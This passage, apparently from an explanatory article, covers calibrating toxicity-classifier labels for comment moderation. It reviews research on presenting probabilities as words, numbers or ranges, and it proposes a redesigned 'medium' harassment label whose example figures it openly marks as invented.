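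These estimates have wide margins of error, however. With 14 harmful comments out of 200, the true precision of "medium" could be from 4% to 11%, so it might be below the threshold. Reviewing several hundred more "medium" comments would narrow the range. The "negligible" estimate is based on one harmful comment, and the true number at that level could be anywhere from almost zero to about 500. Reviewers' mistakes also matter most there, because wrongly marking 1% of the benign comments as harmful would add about ten false cases to the one real one. A second person should therefore check every comment that the first marks as harmful.

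Averages can also hide errors in opposite directions. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which Perspective API gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. A site with many comments in both languages needs a separate table for each. Long comments also need a separate check, because Perspective API scored only the first 501 characters, so a comment that turned abusive later could still get a low score.

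The third step is to recalibrate. If the vendor returns only labels, the developer can use the precision column to convert them to probabilities, reading "high" as 30% when choosing a setting. If the vendor returns scores, the developer can fit a temperature and a base-rate correction on half of the reviewed comments and test them on the other half. The fit has to allow for the uneven sampling, because each reviewed "negligible" comment in the table represents 94 comments and each "high" one represents only five.

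Developers who use a general-purpose model as their classifier may need fewer examples. In *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026) trained a small add-on that adjusts a model's confidence in its next answer based on how well the model handles the labeled examples in its prompt. On tasks the add-on had not been trained on, including spotting toxic comments, it reduced the average expected calibration error (ECE) of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 12.2% to 4.5%.

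The last step is to repeat the check every few months and after every model change. For benchmarks, Pozzobon and colleagues recommend regularly rescoring a fixed control set of texts, and a site can do the same with a few hundred old comments. If the old comments' scores change, the vendor has changed the model. If the scores stay the same but precision falls, either the traffic has changed or the reviewers have become more lenient. Reviewers can find out which by relabeling some of the old comments without seeing their earlier answers.

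## Words, numbers or both: tests of the alternatives

A developer who has measured how often "medium" comments are harmful still has to decide whether to show moderators a word, a number or both. Nobody seems to have compared these formats on moderation labels, but psychologists have compared them on climate and intelligence reports. In the climate experiments by Budescu and colleagues, numerical ranges printed beside the words helped readers more than a separate table did.

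### Brackets, tables and tooltips

In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues tested four formats on 924 people, about half of them Australian. Everyone read the same eight sentences from American intelligence reports, such as a forecast that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. For each sentence, participants gave the lowest, best and highest probability they thought the writers had in mind.

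One group saw only the words. Another could click a link to open ODNI's table of words and ranges. A third could hover over a word to see its range in a pop-up box. The last group saw the range in brackets after the word.

The researchers measured the overlap between each reader's range and ODNI's by dividing the width the two ranges shared by the total width they covered. ODNI defines "very unlikely" as 5–20%. If a reader takes it to mean 1–15%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover, an overlap of 53%.

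| Format | Average overlap | Best estimates inside ODNI's range |
|---|---|---|
| Word only | 32% | 59% |
| Table behind a link | 39% | 64% |
| Tooltip | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The 66% is an average overlap between ranges, not the share of readers who understood the words. The last column is closer to that share. With brackets, about four in five best estimates fell within ODNI's ranges.

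The table and the tooltip had little effect, partly because most people never opened them. Only 47% of the people given a link to the table clicked it, and those who did opened the table for an average of two of the eight sentences. In the tooltip group, 46% said they had used the feature, even though the instructions pointed it out. Wintle and colleagues had added those instructions after only 4 of 12 people in a pilot noticed the tooltip. A moderator with a long queue is probably even less likely to look up a definition in the vendor's documentation.

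Among people who used the table or tooltip at least once, average overlap was 44% for the table and 49% for the tooltip, still well below the result for brackets. Many of these people looked up only some of the words, so the figures may understate how much a definition helps someone who reads it.

The experiment's results also differ in part from the earlier findings about regressive reading. People read the two extreme phrases as closer to 50% than ODNI intends, but they read "likely" as 73% on average and "unlikely" as 29%, both slightly further from 50% than the midpoints of ODNI's ranges (67.5% and 32.5%). A vendor therefore shouldn't assume that people will read every label as closer to 50% than intended.

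### A less strict measure

Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, argue that this measure of overlap is too strict, because it penalizes readers for being precise. ODNI's range for "likely" is 55–80%. Someone who takes the word to mean 60–75% doesn't disagree with ODNI, but gets an overlap of only 60%, because their range is 15 points wide and ODNI's is 25.

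They reanalyzed the same data by calculating what share of each reader's range fell inside ODNI's, which gives this reader 100%. They also left out answers in which the lowest value was above the highest, whereas Wintle's team had rearranged those answers into a logical order.

The average overlap rose to 82% for brackets, 60% each for the table and the tooltip, and 51% for words alone. Brackets still came first by a wide margin. The choice of measure therefore affects the estimate of how well readers understood the words overall, but not which format did best.

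The newer measure can give scores that are too high. A reader who thinks "likely" always means 79–80% also scores 100%, even though a writer might have used the word to mean 57%. The original measure would give that reader 4%. The best estimates are probably the most useful figures for most moderation teams, and the two analyses nearly agree on them. When the range was in brackets, 82% of best estimates fell inside ODNI's range in one analysis and 83% in the other.

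Neither analysis tests for another possible misunderstanding. If a report describes an attack as "likely (55–80%)", the range in brackets defines "likely", but a reader could easily take it as the analyst's estimate for that attack, which might really be 75–85%. Mandel and Irwin therefore urge caution about recommending brackets, even though brackets did best.

A moderator could misread the cut points in "medium (0.4–0.7)" in the same way, as a 40–70% chance that the comment is harassment.

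### Leaving out the word

Mandel and Irwin suggest giving only the estimate, as a number, which is one way to avoid confusing it with a definition. They cite their own experiment with 1,202 people. Participants saw NATO's scale, on which "unlikely" means 10–40% and "likely" means 60–90%. They then read a forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians, for example that it was "likely" half would survive, and estimated the probability the analyst had in mind.

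| Format of the forecast | Best estimates inside NATO's range | Best estimates within a point of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Word only | 40% | 37% |
| Word and range | 69% | 9% |
| Range only | 69% | 6% |

The range alone worked as well as the range and the word together. People who saw only the word did much worse, even if they had chosen to look at the scale again just before answering. Their median answers for "likely" and "unlikely" were both about 50%.

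Some people in the word-only group may have answered 50% to mean "I don't know". About 11% of the group gave 50% with almost no gap between their lowest and highest values, which suggests that they couldn't translate the word into a probability at all. The scenario may also have misled people, because the forecast was about half of the civilians and a careless reader might have given that half as the answer. People who saw only words did better with the sentences that Wintle's team took from real reports, although the two official scales differ.

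Adding a word to a number can also make people's estimates of a risk less accurate. Knapp, Gardner and Woolf (2016) told one group about the risks of a cancer treatment using a term such as "common" with a figure such as "up to 1 in 10", and another group using the figure alone. Both groups overestimated the risks, but the group that saw the words overestimated them by much more.

If a label includes both a word and a number, their order may matter. When people think of an "improbable" exam grade, they tend to pick one that no student got, not one that a few students got. Jenkins and colleagues found the same tendency with "unlikely" and "unlikely [20% chance]", but not with "20% chance [unlikely]", according to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*. Readers seem to give more weight to whichever part comes first.

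When the number came before the word, people's answers were spread fairly evenly above and below the correct one. With the number alone, most answers were too low. This is some evidence for giving both, with the number first, although "low" and "medium" may not affect readers the same way as "unlikely", a negative word.

### Adding and multiplying

Words make it harder to combine several probabilities. In four experiments reported in *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers*, Mandel, Dhami and colleagues (2021) had people average and multiply sets of four probabilities. Some saw words such as "likely", and others saw single numbers such as 0.75. Both intelligence analysts and people without that experience answered more accurately and consistently with numbers.

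In the last experiment, which had 343 participants, those who saw ranges such as 0.70 to 0.80 did no better than those who saw words.

An example shows why ranges might not help. Suppose four comments have chances of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 of being harmful. Adding these gives an expected two harmful comments. If the comments are independent, multiplying the chances gives about a 2% chance that all four are harmful.

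On ODNI's scale, these comments would be "very likely", "likely", "unlikely" and "very unlikely" to be harmful. Someone who had only ODNI's ranges would need to do each calculation twice, with the low ends and then the high ends. They would get 1.6 to 2.4 harmful comments, and a 0.4% to 7% chance that all four are harmful. Many people would guess instead. Mandel and colleagues found that people who saw single numbers were more likely to calculate than to guess, which partly explained why they did better.

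A policy lead needs this arithmetic to estimate how much harmful content is in a queue, so a dashboard of totals should give single numbers even if the moderators' screen uses words. Moderators who judge one comment at a time rarely need the arithmetic.

### Scales based on how people already use the words

An organization could also choose ranges that match what its readers already think the words mean. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) asked 34 Canadian intelligence analysts to rate how well each probability from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten, fit each of eight phrases. They averaged the ratings into a curve for each phrase and put the cut point between neighboring phrases where the two curves crossed. If a moderation team thought "low" and "medium" fit a 30% chance equally well, the cut point between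 those labels would be 30%.

When the scale was tested against the judgments of 27 British analysts, an average of 79% of the judgments fit it, compared with 53% for the American intelligence scale and 56% for the one used by Britain's own Defence Intelligence. A simpler method that used only the best-fitting number for each phrase, rather than the full curve, required fewer questions but reached only 58%.

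In the same study, Ho and colleagues based a climate scale on how Americans use the words. British and Australian answers fit this scale better than they fit the IPCC's.

| Phrase | IPCC's range | Range based on American readers |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | over 90% | 75–100% |
| Likely | over 66% | 40–75% |
| Unlikely | under 33% | 15–40% |
| Very unlikely | under 10% | 0–15% |

Some of the better fit is probably due to the wider ranges at the two ends. More answers fall within a wider range, but the word then tells readers less. The new "likely" also starts at 40%, because the climate scale had only four phrases and none of them meant "about even", so the ranges for "likely" and "unlikely" had to meet. A report could therefore describe something as likely when it probably won't happen.

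A vendor could use the same method on "low", "medium" and "high" by asking a few dozen customers to rate each word. The result would be easy to understand, but if most people think "low" covers anything up to 30%, a site that needs a 5% threshold would still have to use the score.

### Eight people's ideas of "confidence"

Most of these experiments tested whether readers knew what number a word stood for, not whether they knew what the number measured. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) examined whether people understood what a chatbot's confidence in an answer measured. They interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 about mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a drug's side effects. Each answer came with a confidence indicator, such as "high" or "85%".

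All eight people interviewed wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they had different ideas of what that meant. Some thought a percentage was the chance that the answer was correct. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was correct, or the share that came from the cited source. One said that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

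These readings call for different behavior. Suppose an answer has 20 sentences and a confidence of 85%. If 85% is the chance that the whole answer is correct, the answer may contain no errors. If it is the share of sentences that are correct, three are wrong, and the reader should look for them. A reader who thinks it means the chatbot has already checked the answer would do nothing.

Moderators can misread "Harassment: 85% confidence" in similar ways. They could take it as the chance that the comment breaks the rules, the share of readers who would object to the comment, or a measure of how abusive it is.

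Most of the eight young people preferred percentages to words because percentages seemed more exact. A few found percentages vague too, because nothing explained how the chatbot had arrived at them. The group is too small to show how common each view is, but even a precise number can leave people unsure what it refers to.

Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 American adults who use AI chatbots. For health or medical advice, 79% thought it important to know when the chatbot wasn't confident. Yet asking a chatbot for its confidence was one of the least common ways of checking an answer. People more often looked online or read the sources.

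### More trust without better understanding

In the experiment, Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 American chatbot users one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some people saw a correct answer and others a wrong one, such as advice to water the plant every day.

The screenshots also differed in what they showed alongside the answer. Some people saw a "high" or "low" confidence label, either as plain text or in a speech bubble. Others saw a percentage (85% or 30%), icons for the sources, or the icons with a sentence about how much the sources agreed. A control group saw only the answer. Everyone rated their trust in the chatbot from 1 to 5, learned whether the answer was correct, and rated their trust again.

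Before learning the truth, people who had seen the plain labels trusted the chatbot slightly more than people who had seen percentages, by 0.13 standard deviations. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who saw the label would be more trusting about 54% of the time, ignoring ties. Neither group's trust differed significantly from that of people who saw no indicator.

After people learned whether the answer was correct, their trust showed no detectable difference between the formats. It depended almost entirely on whether the answer was correct. In about 91% of random pairings, a person who had seen a correct answer would be more trusting than a person who had seen a wrong one.

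The small advantage for labels isn't a reason to prefer them, because the researchers paired high and low confidence with right and wrong answers alike, so the indicator gave no information about whether an answer was correct. People still rated answers as more accurate when the indicator showed high confidence (3.77) than when it showed low confidence (3.62). That difference was about as large as the one between their ratings of correct answers (3.77) and wrong answers (3.62).

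The participants had no way of knowing that the indicator was meaningless. Still, the result shows why a vendor shouldn't choose a format by how much people trust it. Suppose people rate their trust at 4 with one format whether the filter is right or wrong, but with another format they rate it at 4 when the filter is right and 2 when it is wrong. The first format gets more trust on average, even though only the second helps people catch mistakes.

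Trust also fell more after the reveal among people who had seen high confidence, by 0.57 points compared with 0.41. They had probably started from a higher level. Moderators may similarly lose trust in a filter if they find that most comments labelled "high" are harmless.

The participants saw a single screenshot and didn't have to act on it, so the experiment measured impressions rather than decisions. A moderator sees hundreds of labels and finds out how good many of them are, so the second rating is closer to a moderator's situation. First impressions probably matter more to a developer comparing filters on vendors' websites.

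Credibility can also depend on whether the predicted event happens. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that forecasters who gave an event a low probability seemed more credible if they had used numbers and the event then happened, but more credible if they had used words and it didn't. For high probabilities, the format made no difference.

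### The case against numbers

A common objection to numbers is false precision. A classifier score of 0.8347 looks like a careful measurement even if the model is badly calibrated. Ho and colleagues mention this as a reason people avoid exact figures. A developer can mostly avoid the problem by rounding and showing where the figure came from. Writing "14 of 200 comments checked" instead of "7.0%" makes it clear that the evidence is limited.

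Dhami and Mandel (2021), in *Words or numbers?*, accept that numerical estimates are harder to get from analysts and that readers with poor number skills may misunderstand them. They reply that training and practice can reduce these problems, while vagueness is inherent in words. On balance, they favor numbers for intelligence reports.

The argument about effort is weaker for classifiers, because the model produces a number anyway. Checking what the number means on a particular site takes work, but a site that uses words has to do the same checking.

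The worry about number skills has some support. Among the groups in Wintle and colleagues' study who could see ODNI's numbers in some form, people with better number skills gave ranges closer to ODNI's, with a correlation of about 0.25. Printing a range therefore won't help everyone equally. It would be sensible to give moderators a plain instruction as well, so that nobody has to interpret a percentage to do the job.

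Many people who write assessments prefer words to numbers. An eight-year trial in a Canadian intelligence unit suggests that this preference can change. Wintle and colleagues recount that an analyst named Barnes promoted putting figures out of ten beside the words, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Staff resisted at first, especially to percentages, because readers might think that someone had calculated them scientifically. Barnes reported that people got used to the numbers and paid more attention to the judgments behind them. The account comes from someone who wanted the trial to succeed, but it covers several years of real work.

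Some writers may prefer words because they want to persuade. *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (Thaler, Toma and Wang, 2024) reports two experiments in which people used language strategically when they wanted to persuade someone. In one, academic researchers described the effect sizes in economics papers to government policymakers. The experiments didn't include software companies, but a company that sells a filter has a similar incentive, since "high-confidence detection" sounds better than "30% of the comments we flagged were harmful". Customers therefore have good reason to ask for the number, particularly if the vendor seems reluctant to give it.

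The best argument for words may be that they help people decide what to do. Collins and Mandel found that words convey an implied recommendation more clearly than they convey a probability, and that numbers do the reverse. A moderator who sees "7%" may understand the odds and still not know whether to publish the comment.

Interface designers often advise showing a category or a suggested action instead of a raw score, which makes sense if a tool's users all want to do the same thing. One interviewee told Warren and colleagues that confidence would help him decide "how much research I should put in myself". The suggestion "check this answer" might have been as useful to him as a percentage.

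Moderation sites have different goals, so each site should write its own instruction. It should also keep the instruction separate from the probability, so that nobody reads "low" as permission to skip a comment.

### One label, redesigned

Suppose the newspaper's moderation queue shows "Harassment: medium" beside a comment. The newspaper has checked 200 comments with that label and found that 14 broke its rules. The new label could look like this (all figures are invented):

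> This comment is rated medium for likelihood of harassment (filter score 0.4–0.7). About 7 in 100 comments with this rating broke our harassment rules (14 of 200 checked in November). We have not rated its severity. We are holding the comment so you can read it before you approve or remove it.

Some parts of this design have experiments behind them, though none of those experiments used moderation labels.

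| Part of the label | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| A range beside the word | Tested with probability words in climate and intelligence reports |
| The number before the word | Tested with "unlikely" |
| The name of the quantity, "likelihood of harassment" | Inferred from interviews and experiments in which people misread "confidence" |
| Precision on the site's own comments | Inferred from the large gap there can be between a score and the true chance of harm |
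| A suggested action | Inferred from the finding that numbers convey recommendations less clearly than words do |

The score range is the part of the label most likely to mislead, so it appears after the measured figure and is named a filter score. If moderators still confuse the two, the newspaper could show the range only to the developers who set thresholds.

The measured figure also has weaknesses. It is an average for all "medium" comments, whatever their scores, and an estimate from only 200 of them. Moderators should use it to decide how much weight to give the filter, and then judge the comment by reading it.

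"7 in 100" could also make people careless. A tired moderator who knows that 93 out of 100 of these comments are fine may start approving them unread. The instruction to read the comment is meant to prevent this, but it might not work.

A developer choosing a threshold needs different information, because the choice affects every comment. The settings page could expand "block medium and above" to "block medium and above: last month this would have removed about 440 harmful comments and 2,560 benign ones". The totals are invented and come from the earlier example of checking each level. This wording is also untested, but it describes consequences the developer would otherwise have to guess from the word "medium".

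The newspaper could test the new label by showing it to half of its moderators for two weeks while the other half kept the old one. At the end, it would ask everyone how many out of 100 "medium" comments break the harassment rules and compare their answers with 7. Because moderators with the new label might all answer "7" and still let more harassment through than before, someone who can't see the labels would also need to review a sample of both groups' decisions and count how many benign comments each group removed and how many harmful ones it published.
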